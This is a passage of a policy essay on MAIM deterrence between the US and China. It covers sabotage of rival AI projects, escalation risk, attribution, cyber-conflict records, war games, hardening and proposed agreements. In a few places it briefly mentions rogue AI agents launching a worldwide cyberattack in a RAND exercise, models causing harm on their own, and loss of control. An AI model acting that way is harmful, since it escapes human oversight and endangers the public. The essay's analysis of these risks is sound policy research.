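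Everyone in this scenario responds sensibly to what they can see, which is why misperception is such a concern in the RAND critique. Something like the scenario's early steps has already happened. In February 2024, American agencies announced that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of power, water and transport systems, in some cases at least five years earlier. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those systems in a future conflict. China denied this, and the United States did not respond with force.

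The later steps depend on why a government would hurry. In a nuclear crisis, it might hurry because attacking first may protect it. Suppose a government would lose 3 units by attacking first and 10 if its rival attacked, and attacking first would prevent the rival's attack. The government then does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of a rival's attack is above 30 percent. Its rival can reason the same way, so when one side becomes more afraid of an attack, the other has more reason to fear one too.

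Sabotaging an AI project does not offer that protection. Wrecking a data center delays the rival's project but leaves its hackers and missiles intact, so the attacker takes the loss of 3 and can still suffer the loss of 10. The pressure to hurry therefore comes mainly from the risk that the chance to sabotage the project may disappear. That usually allows more time than a nuclear alarm. A Soviet missile would have reached the United States in about half an hour, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years. But a hacker's access can vanish overnight if an engineer updates the software, so "hair-trigger" describes covert cyberattacks better than the conflict as a whole.

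Uncertainty can also make leaders more cautious. Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute about nuclear forces that AI helps to hide, expects constant uncertainty to encourage arms racing and aggressive spying. But he says it might also weaken the incentive to strike first, since an attacker could not be sure what it would hit. The same may be true of AI projects, since a government that doesn't know how advanced its rival is may also not know which of a dozen sites it would have to attack.

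### Accidents and decisions

Mueller signed the warning about a hair trigger in March 2025. Six months later, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he wrote that the historical evidence strongly supports the view that wars do not start by accident. He cited the historian Geoffrey Blainey and the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg.

The two positions are compatible if a hair trigger means that leaders might decide too quickly and on bad evidence. A president who misreads a satellite image and attacks a harmless laboratory has made a mistake, but has still chosen to attack. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study that Mueller co-wrote, separates accidental escalation, which nobody ordered, from inadvertent escalation, in which a government acts deliberately without realizing that its enemy will see the act as a major step.

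In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Neither government wanted a war, even after the collision, and they settled the matter with a carefully worded letter.

Inadvertent escalation is the more serious risk for MAIM. Rehman asks how far AI systems built for conventional forces will become entangled with nuclear command. American nuclear command already consists of more than 250 separate systems. A Chinese officer who ordered an attack on a commercial cloud provider might intend only to stop a training run. If American nuclear forces also relied on that provider, Washington might think China was trying to blind them before a larger attack.

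Even so, Mueller's chapter is less alarming than the commentary. He sees no clear reason why deterrence would work less well against wars over AI than against other wars, unless leaders believe AI makes the world much more dangerous. He also expects leaders to avoid risks they know are large. The exception matters because the argument for MAIM assumes that leaders will come to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Mueller's view therefore applies to a world in which most leaders do not yet believe this, while the commentary describes one in which they do and have also promised to attack.

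Mueller also sets aside the possibility of AI systems gaining control of weapons on a large scale and starting wars themselves, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term. His point about accidents is weaker where a machine makes the decision. Rehman reports that Russia has apparently kept Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Neither arrangement concerns data centers, but a large cyberattack could affect either one if it reached the wrong network.

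### Attacks too small to punish

If wars result from decisions, the harm an attacker expects to suffer matters a great deal. Mueller points out that sabotaging AI would seldom put many of the attacker's troops in danger, so the victim has to threaten the attacking country itself rather than rely on inflicting losses in battle. Existing nuclear and conventional forces deter large attacks well enough, but not attacks below some level of damage. Mueller thinks nobody, including the victim, can be sure in advance where that level is. An American president might learn only after a training run was ruined whether it seemed worth a military response.

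Punishment deters an attack when the attacker expects more harm than gain. The expected harm is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, times the chance that it then retaliates, times the harm the retaliation would do. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Attack | Attacker's gain | Chance of identification | Chance of retaliation | Harm if it comes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
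| Covertly spoiling a training run | 2 | 30% | 50% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Shutting down data centers by cyberattack | 5 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 5.6 |
| Hitting data centers with missiles | 10 | 100% | 95% | 100 | 95 |

The missile strike is clearly a bad idea, the large cyberattack is a close call, and the covert attack is worthwhile. The covert attack would still be worthwhile if the victim were certain to retaliate once it identified the attacker, because the expected harm would rise only to 1.5. If the victim instead improved its chance of identifying the attacker to 90 percent, the expected harm would be 2.25, and the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

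Governments have several ways to make limited retaliation more believable. Mueller mentions public commitments that a leader could not abandon without political damage. Another way is to place likely targets near civilians, so that an attack seems more likely to escalate. Hendrycks recommends the opposite, building data centers away from cities. An attack on a remote data center would be less deadly, but it may also be more likely. A government that expects some sabotage whatever it does should prefer the remote site.

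Some threats are credible without such help because carrying them out would benefit the victim. If China sabotaged an American laboratory, for instance, Washington could cut Chinese companies off from the advanced chips they rent abroad. That would slow a competitor with only modest harm to the United States, so Beijing would have little reason to think Washington was bluffing.

An explicit red line can also make a threat of retaliation more credible, but an attacker can stay just below it. If Washington announced that it would respond with force to any sabotage that closed a major data center for a month, an attacker could close several for three weeks each. Leaders also dislike committing themselves in advance, and Mueller observes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. In September 2022, for example, Russia said that the United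 States would cross a red line by giving Ukraine longer-range missiles. Ukraine was firing American ones by October 2023, and Russia did not attack the United States. Each such case gives a potential saboteur a reason to discount the next warning.

### Finding out who did it

Attributing sabotage can take longer than an AI race allows. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate. The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months later. That delay is longer than the American lead in AI as Wildeford and Delaney estimated it in 2025. NotPetya also shows that sabotage can do damage far beyond the country where it starts without widening the conflict. The United States responded with sanctions and later criminal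 charges.

AI may make it harder to assign blame for sabotage. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes exercises in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correct attribution was a key need, because it would shape how other countries responded. Mazarr expects a long series of real incidents in which criminals or terrorists misuse AI, or models cause harm on their own. If such incidents were common, a laboratory whose systems failed would have to consider whether the cause was a foreign government, a criminal, its own model or an ordinary bug. During a crisis, officials might blame a foreign government too soon.

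A victim is more likely to trace repeated sabotage than a single attack. If it has a 30 percent chance of tracing each covert attack, independently of the others, the chance that six attacks all stay secret is only about 12 percent. One covert attack may escape punishment, but a campaign probably would not. Mueller advises governments against secretly attacking a serious adversary unless they are confident the attack is worthwhile and are ready for exposure and escalation.

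Even if MAIM can discourage a project without attribution, the conflict will stay limited only if the victim knows who sabotaged it. If the victim blames the wrong country, it draws that country into the conflict, and if it blames nobody, it cannot negotiate because it doesn't know who attacked it or what they want. A government that wants its sabotage to serve as a warning has to let the victim know who was responsible, which gives up the secrecy that protected it from punishment.

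### The record of cyber operations

Researchers who study cyber conflict have mostly found that states show restraint. In 2014 the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness published a count of 110 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of rivals they examined had used cyber operations against each other. Cyberattacks accompanied Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, but none of the incidents started a war.

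Erica and Shawn Lonergan explained this pattern in their 2023 book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*. A government that wants to retaliate through cyberspace may not have access to a suitable target in time. The effects of an attack are uncertain and usually limited, so the damage seldom seems to justify a military response. Cyber operations can also help leaders avoid violence. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Donald Trump called off airstrikes, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

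In a 2019 study, Jacquelyn Schneider and Sarah Kreps, whose chapter describes the dangers of the "pre-AGI zone," asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. People were considerably less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one.

The clearest exception came in May 2019, when Israel stopped a cyberattack and soon afterward bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. But Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and airstrikes that weekend, so the cyberattack did not start the violence.

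This evidence is reassuring about ordinary hacking, but it doesn't rule out considerable danger from a long campaign of sabotage. When something has not happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians can put its probability below roughly 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. For 110 incidents without a war, that gives an upper limit of about 2.7 percent per incident. At that rate, a campaign of 25 attacks would have about a 50 percent chance of starting a war. The true rate is probably much lower, but the count alone isn't enough to show that.

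Most of those incidents were also far milder than an attack on a project that both governments considered vital. The Lonergans' reasons for restraint would be weaker in that case. A state planning to sabotage AI projects would prepare its access years ahead, and so would its rival. If American leaders thought a six-month delay would let China reach superintelligence first, they would hardly consider the damage limited, even if every server still worked.

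### How players behave in exercises

Schneider also studied a series of war games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. Players hesitated to launch cyberattacks because they feared escalation, yet they responded with restraint when an opponent launched them. If real governments behave the same way, a state might hold back from low-level sabotage that its rival would have tolerated.

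Games about AI are less reassuring. In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, teams play AI companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI." The game's developers say this concern has grown. They drew their lessons from facilitators who had run 43 games over four years.

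RAND has held its own exercises on how the American government might respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first to get AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Such a response need not mean an attack, but those procedures also give officials a chance to raise doubts, so the result fits the RAND authors' fear that a belief in decisive advantage would shorten deliberation.

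Such exercises are better at revealing how people reason than at measuring how often they would attack. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes exploratory games from analytic ones, in which designers control the variables, run the game many times and test a specific hypothesis. Analytic games could test whether an announced policy of sabotage makes military escalation more common. If players escalated in 20 percent of games without the policy and 40 percent with it, researchers would need about 80 games of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even that doubling at the usual standard of statistical significance. Intelligence Rising's 43 games fall well short of that, and they were not a controlled comparison. The players also knew that nobody would die, which may have made military action easier to choose.

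### Staying on the lower rungs

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the danger is real, writing that without cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable" among rational states. Their answer is the escalation ladder, whose small first steps are meant to leave time to talk. The US and Chinese governments have ways to do so. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. A government that found sabotage in its data centers could raise it through such contacts before deciding how to respond.

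The ladder also gives both sides places to stop. Schelling argued that wars stay limited when the enemies can recognize the same conspicuous boundary without negotiating it, such as a river or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. The line between cyberattacks and physical attacks could be another such boundary, and the survey by Kreps and Schneider suggests that ordinary Americans already recognize it. Boundaries within cyberspace are much less obvious, because corrupting a model, shutting down its data center and cutting the data center's power may all begin with the same kind of intrusion.

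An escalation ladder also works only if both governments interpret each step the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its project and ignores demands for transparency after several rounds of interference, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could consider further steps. But a peaceful company would also harden its project after repeated sabotage. A government that took this as proof of hostility could end up launching larger attacks in response to the effects of its earlier ones.

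The main obstacle to restraint is that minor sabotage may not accomplish enough, since it delays a project only slightly. A state that wanted only to express concern could stop there, but one that believed its survival was at stake would see the project continuing and would have to choose between accepting the result and escalating to physical attack.

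## Whether protection and reassurance would be safer than threats

The critics would rather make sabotage look futile or unnecessary, so that a rival never has to decide whether to attempt it. MAIM's proponents object that an AI project nobody can sabotage is exactly what frightens other states.

### Three ways to discourage an attack

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the options into three approaches. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack look unlikely to succeed. "Threaten and respond" makes the consequences of attacking look too severe, and "reassure and reward" makes leaving the rival alone look better than attacking.

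In a simplified model, a government attacks a rival when *p* × *G* − *c* is greater than *v*, where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain from success, *c* is the expected cost of attacking, and *v* is the value of leaving the rival alone. Suppose *p* is 0.6, *G* is 10, *c* is 2 and *v* is 3. Attacking is worth 4, so the government attacks. The rival can prevent this with protection that cuts *p* to 0.4, threats that raise *c* to 4, or reassurance that raises *v* to 5.

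Now suppose the government expects disaster if it does nothing, so that *v* is −10. It would attack even with a 10 percent chance of success, because a result of −1 is better than −10. This is why Mueller thinks reassurance can't be separated from deterrence.

Protection includes interceptors, decoys, stronger buildings and spare capacity, some of it in allied countries, as well as guarding AI researchers against assassination and bribery. The defender pays for most of this whether or not anyone attacks, and it can also slow the defender's progress. By the earlier estimate, an attack that destroys a third of a country's computing delays it by about six months. A country could guard against that by keeping a third of its computing idle, but this would also put its research about six months behind. The reserve is practical only if it is used for other work in normal times, such as answering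 customers' questions.

The "preempt" half of Mueller's first approach involves destroying an adversary's means of attack before it can use them. He warns that this form of protection could start a major war.

Threats may cost less than protection, because the United States already pays for forces meant to fight China. But threats are hard to make credible, especially against small attacks that a government can deny carrying out.

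Mueller's examples of reassurance range from joint research between American and Chinese companies to leaving American AI infrastructure vulnerable on purpose, for which he cites the MAIM proposal. Even a multinational project that excluded China might reassure Chinese leaders somewhat, if they expected America's allies to restrain the United States. But reputations change slowly, and a suspicious government can nearly always find something to confirm its suspicions. Mueller thinks reassurance may work better with other countries than between the United States and China, at least for now.

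The approaches can also conflict. A country can't protect itself as much as possible and also reassure rivals by staying vulnerable. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's hostility but also give it better tools for an attack, and forces able to punish an attacker can also strike first. Mueller therefore favors measures that create few of these conflicts, such as better attribution and spare capacity. He also wants specialists to play the attacker and look for weak points, since the most important ones may not be obvious. But private companies own most of the American AI sector, and he expects them to resist measures that reduce efficiency unless they see the need.

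### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr combines several of these measures in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States could make its promise official doctrine. They would work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. They would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that neither seemed intent on subjugating the other.

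The United States would meanwhile collect much more intelligence on foreign AI, and on accidents and misuse. Mazarr expects such intelligence to become more important than intelligence on rival armed forces. The United States would also keep investing in AI so that no rival gained a decisive lead.

Mazarr's plan centers on resilience. It calls for hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, and for making society as a whole better able to withstand disruption, including through far better cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and practice at keeping services running when some systems have failed. He wants an attacker to know that the victim would survive and could retaliate in many ways, as a nuclear power could after a first strike.

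Mazarr relies heavily on intelligence about a rival's AI, although the RAND critics had argued that such intelligence would be too unreliable to justify a war. A false alarm does much less harm when the response is defensive, because a government that repaired its networks after every alarm would often waste effort but would not bomb another country.

The promise and the resilience also support each other. A government that expects to survive a surprise attack can wait to see whether its rival keeps its word. It couldn't take that risk if it expected the attack to cripple it, however sincere the promise.

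### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) begin with the danger of an all-out race in which each country believes the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI sector more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

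*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review dated two days after the paper, describes the specific measures. The government would create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, and would coordinate the work through the Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office. The intelligence center would monitor foreign AI development and identify destabilizing military uses early enough for others to prepare countermeasures. The measures would also harden and disperse AI infrastructure, add redundancy, and protect the people who work on it.

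The reviewer doubts that all this would be "relatively low-cost", as Frelinger and Mueller put it, and points out that new defense agencies often slow decisions down. The reviewer also sees a contradiction in the paper, which rejects MAIM because states can't tell when a rival is nearing AGI but expects the new center to spot dangerous applications in time. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a research breakthrough can happen inside one building while weapons still have to be built and tested. For example, the tens of thousands of orbital interceptors in Pimpale's account of a disarming strike would be hard to miss.

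A more serious objection in *Analytical Evaluation Report* is that self-improving AI might increase the leader's advantages faster than anyone could adapt. A country that endured the transition would then only have postponed its defeat.

Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026) argues that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still come out ahead if it suffered less from accidents and misuse. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, 2026) considers how AGI might instead let the leader turn a temporary lead into lasting economic dominance.

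Suppose advanced AI is worth 10 a year to each of two countries. The leader gets it now but loses 4 a year to AI accidents. The follower gets it two years later and loses only 2 a year. After eight years, each has gained 48, and from then on the follower is ahead. But if each country's net benefit also grows by a fixed percentage every year after it gets the technology, the follower catches up only when the growth rate is below about 15 percent. With faster growth, the leader's two extra years are always worth more than the follower's better safety.

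Jackson writes about accidents and misuse, but the argument also matters for attacks by a rival. The same backups can protect a company from a malfunctioning AI agent and from a foreign hacker, so the company has a commercial reason to pay for some of them. A government that expects to do well in second place also has less reason to sabotage whoever is first.

### Exposed or hardened

Resilient Equilibrium and Rideout both include hardening, which Hendrycks and Khoja warn rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The anonymous reviewer also worries that Beijing might take Rideout's hardened data centers as a sign that the United States was preparing a bid for dominance.

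Mueller accepts that a state's vulnerability can reassure a rival, but only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to deter that state from future misbehavior. He suspects nuclear weapons may be a special case, because a few warheads can do so much harm. He also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI sector vulnerable enough, given its size, its redundancy and its many private owners. To reassure China in this way, Washington might have to stop companies from building spare data centers that they want for commercial reasons.

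Whether hardening would provoke an attack depends on what the rival could still do if it waited. For illustration, suppose Chinese leaders would count American dominance as a loss of 100 and attacking an American project as a loss of 20. An attack today has a 60 percent chance of stopping the project. Let *q* be the chance that the project is a bid for dominance. If China attacks now, its expected loss is 20 + 40*q*.

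If the project stays exposed, China can wait, learn what the project is, and attack only if the danger is real. Its expected loss is then 60*q*, which is lower than the loss from attacking now unless China is already certain of the danger. If hardening cuts the success rate of a later attack to 10 percent, that attack is no longer worth making, and waiting means an expected loss of 100*q*.

| Chance that a later attack would succeed | China attacks now if *q* is above |
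|---|---|
| 60% (no hardening) | 100% (it waits) |
| 50% (slight hardening) | 67% |
| 10% (thorough hardening) | 33% |

Hardening can therefore bring an attack forward, as MAIM's defenders argue. But the critics are right that an attack would not be worthwhile once the hardening is finished, because China would then lose 20 by attacking and reduce its expected loss by 10 at most. The danger is while the hardening is under way, and Hendrycks expects security strong enough to keep out a superpower to take many years.

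Israel faced a similar decision when Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. In 2012 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" in which an Israeli attack could no longer stop its program. The hardening created pressure to attack early, but Israel held back for 13 years, and when it attacked, it relied on American bombers to hit Fordow. A country considering an attack on the United States would have much more to fear than Israel did. If the danger of nuclear retaliation raised China's loss from attacking from 20 to 50 in the example, China would attack a project facing thorough hardening only if *q* was above 83 percent.

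The example assumes that China would learn the truth in time to act on it. If it couldn't, it would gain nothing by waiting and would attack now whenever *q* was above 33 percent, whether or not the project was hardened. Leaving projects open to sabotage calms a rival only if the rival can also see what is happening inside them, so this part of MAIM depends heavily on its proposed inspections.

The example also suggests that hardening is safest when it starts early. If Chinese leaders now think there is a 5 percent chance that an American project is a bid for dominance, even thorough hardening would give them little reason to attack. A sudden order to move the leading laboratory's computers underground just as its research was accelerating would be much more dangerous. Spare capacity that companies add as they grow is less alarming than early hardening or a sudden order, because it looks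 like ordinary business.

### Protection for the country that is behind

Hardening the leading country's AI projects takes away a rival's opportunity to attack, while making the rival more resilient removes some of its motive. If Chinese leaders were confident that their missiles, power grid and government could withstand whatever American AI produced, they would have less reason to stop it.

A Chinese version of Rideout could therefore do more to protect American data centers than reinforcing them with concrete would. To gain that protection, the United States would have to tolerate the countermeasures that Fearon describes, such as decoys and better-protected submarines, even though they would make China harder to threaten. It might also have to limit its own missile defenses. A working missile shield is one of the capabilities that Hendrycks expects to provoke sabotage, and the United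 States announced plans for a national one, the Golden Dome, in 2025. Mazarr calls for restraint in using new capabilities, but Beijing would find that restraint hard to believe if it did not extend to such a shield.

China can punish the United States for misusing superintelligence as long as Chinese missiles can reach American cities. If Fearon is right that this vulnerability will last, the United States can protect its data centers and still be vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. China's nuclear weapons can then give it some of the reassurance that MAIM would provide by leaving AI projects open to attack.

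That reassurance does not cover a loss of control, and strong defenses would make it harder for outsiders to intervene in time. Mazarr's resilience program includes work on keeping AI under control, but he doesn't explain how China could be sure the work had succeeded. Rideout explicitly avoids limiting the pace of AI development. For anyone who fears a loss of control more than Chinese or American domination, this is the main reason to prefer MAIM's exposed projects to the RAND alternatives.

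In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues choose vulnerability as part of a broader agreement. In their scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and deliberately enters "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". Publishing the research would make a secret bid for dominance harder, so states would have less need to guess whether an attack was justified. But governments would have to agree to far more than either MAIM or the RAND plans require.

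### Promises between distrustful states

Mazarr admits that the United States and China don't trust each other enough for promises alone to solve the problem. He hopes a promise not to attack would be a foundation for further measures.

India and Pakistan made a promise of this kind in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of the sites. The agreement survived a war in 1999 and several days of missile and drone attacks in May 2025. It doesn't require much trust, because both countries have nuclear weapons and neither could bomb a reactor without the other noticing.

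The United States and China have had less success with a promise about acts done in secret. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

A promise not to attack AI projects would probably do more to prevent missile attacks than to prevent covert sabotage. It could still be worth having, since missile attacks are more likely than sabotage to start a war. However, a state could appear to keep the promise while its hackers prepared to spoil a training run, and if they were discovered, the two governments might be more suspicious of each other than if they had promised nothing.

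China may also have little reason to make the promise. If an exchange of sabotage would help the laggard, as in the earlier example, a mutual promise not to attack mainly protects the leader's more valuable program. China would therefore want something in return, perhaps access to advanced chips or a share of the benefits from American AI. Mueller advises making such rewards continuous and conditional on good behavior. If chips arrived every month rather than all in advance, China would lose future shipments by breaking its promise.

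In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful about a larger commitment, arguing that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. The race model by Abraham and colleagues supports this only if the shared dangers are large and each country trusts the other to hold back. A promise not to attack would require less, because both countries could keep building frontier AI.

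### The case against agreements with China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants agreements limiting AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. They wrote the paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American research organization. They say American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese government would make sure its own companies did not. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations of arms control agreements.

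Dodge and Hochberg's history leaves out some successes. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States did, while American inspectors watched. Russia later violated the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019, but by then the treaty had kept a whole class of missiles out of Europe for decades. Dodge and Hochberg argue more convincingly that AI would be harder to inspect, since the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email.

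Their objection applies much less to a promise not to bomb data centers. The United States could keep that promise without slowing its research, and it would not need inspectors to find out that China had broken it.

They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing, software and skilled people instead of seeking agreements. They cite estimates that the Western advantage in these areas could last five to ten years. But they also describe serious gaps in the existing controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. A government that can't track chips well enough to verify a treaty will also have trouble keeping them from China.

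Denial could also strengthen the motive for an attack. Mueller's example of strategic desperation is Japan in 1941, which attacked Pearl Harbor a few months after the United States cut off most of its oil. The comparison is imperfect, because Japan could hope to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia, while China has its own chip industry and a nuclear arsenal to lose by going to war. But if Washington promised not to attack Chinese AI while trying to stop it by other means, Chinese leaders might reasonably care more about the efforts to stop it than about the promise.

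### A cartel of leading states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, look for an agreement that rivals would join out of self-interest. They argue that AI is too widespread for one country to impose rules on everyone else, and that even the United States and China could not do so together, because other states and private companies matter too much. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set the standards for marking military AI and deny benefits to outsiders. Members would audit one another's military systems and require buyers of their military AI to follow the same rules.

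Vaynman and Volpe's model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate exports of nuclear technology. The group shut India out of sensitive trade until 2008, when it granted a disputed exemption. Vaynman and Volpe also explain why companies might cooperate. Some buyers pay more for certified products, companies outside the group may lose access to valuable markets, and governments can help with the cost of following the rules.

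The cartel would help stability by giving members something to lose if they cheated, as Mueller recommends for any system of rewards. Vaynman and Volpe add that a cheater must not be able to keep its advantage secret for long. The cartel would not protect a data center from attack or limit what a laboratory could research.

Suppose a member gains 3 a month by secretly breaking the rules, and that if discovered it is excluded for two years and loses 1 a month. If the others discover the violation after six months, the cheater gains 18 and loses 24. If they need a year, it gains 36 and still loses 24, so it ends up better off. Slow detection could therefore ruin the cartel even if the advantage from cheating were modest.
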